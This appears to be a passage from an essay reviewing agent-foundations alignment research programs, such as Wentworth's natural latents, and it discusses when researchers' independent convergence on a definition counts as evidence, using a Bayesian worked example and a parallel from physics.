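Jenner, Lang and Chan argue that researchers can think about important problems for years without producing results anyone can use. Working separately also wastes effort, as when Kosoy and Appel rediscovered Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule. And a theorem that nobody uses gets little testing, because people often discover a missing assumption only when they try to apply a result to a new case.

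On the other hand, researchers who build on a definition too early may have to abandon their work when the definition changes. Wentworth's work supports this argument, since the 2025 paper uses neither the resampling definition nor the theorem about summaries. A program that had relied on them in 2022 would have had to start again. Despite his criticism, Soares was glad that Wentworth was trying a different approach, because his own hadn't worked. This is a good argument for pursuing several approaches, but not for leaving them uncompared, since Gillen and Chiang's translations didn't require anyone to give up either theory.

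Some researchers also treat convergence as evidence. After Wentworth and Lorell restated natural latents using the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, one reader became more confident that the concept was useful and not just a product of the original framework, although the same people had produced both versions.

Agreement between researchers is stronger evidence for a definition when they reached it independently. Suppose a definition has an even chance of being the right one, and a researcher working independently will arrive at it with probability 0.8 if it's right and 0.2 if it isn't. If one researcher arrives at it, the chance that it's right rises to 80 percent. If a second arrives at it independently, the chance rises to 94 percent. If the second copied the first, it stays at 80 percent, and if there's an even chance that the second copied the first, it rises to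 86 percent.

The five programs are far from independent. They all start from *Embedded Agency*, their founders discuss each other's drafts, and Eisenstat and Lang have each worked on more than one of the theories. Soares says he arrived at the hope behind natural abstractions independently of Wentworth, but he did so at MIRI, where Garrabrant and Demski worked. Agreement among these researchers may partly reflect their shared reading and conversations.

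Better evidence comes from outside the group. The rediscovered update rule is one case, since Kosoy had read little of the older literature when she began. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out another in a comment on the 2023 review. Wojciech Zurek and others explain why different observers agree about the everyday world by showing that many separate parts of the environment carry copies of the same information. This closely resembles Wentworth's idea of redundancy.

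Riedel added that physicists working on this problem also have to choose how to divide the world into variables. Several, including Riedel, base the choice on location in space, much as Wentworth did in his reply to Jenner, Lang and Chan. This makes Wentworth's reply more plausible for physical objects, but it doesn't show that an AI system would divide its data the same way.
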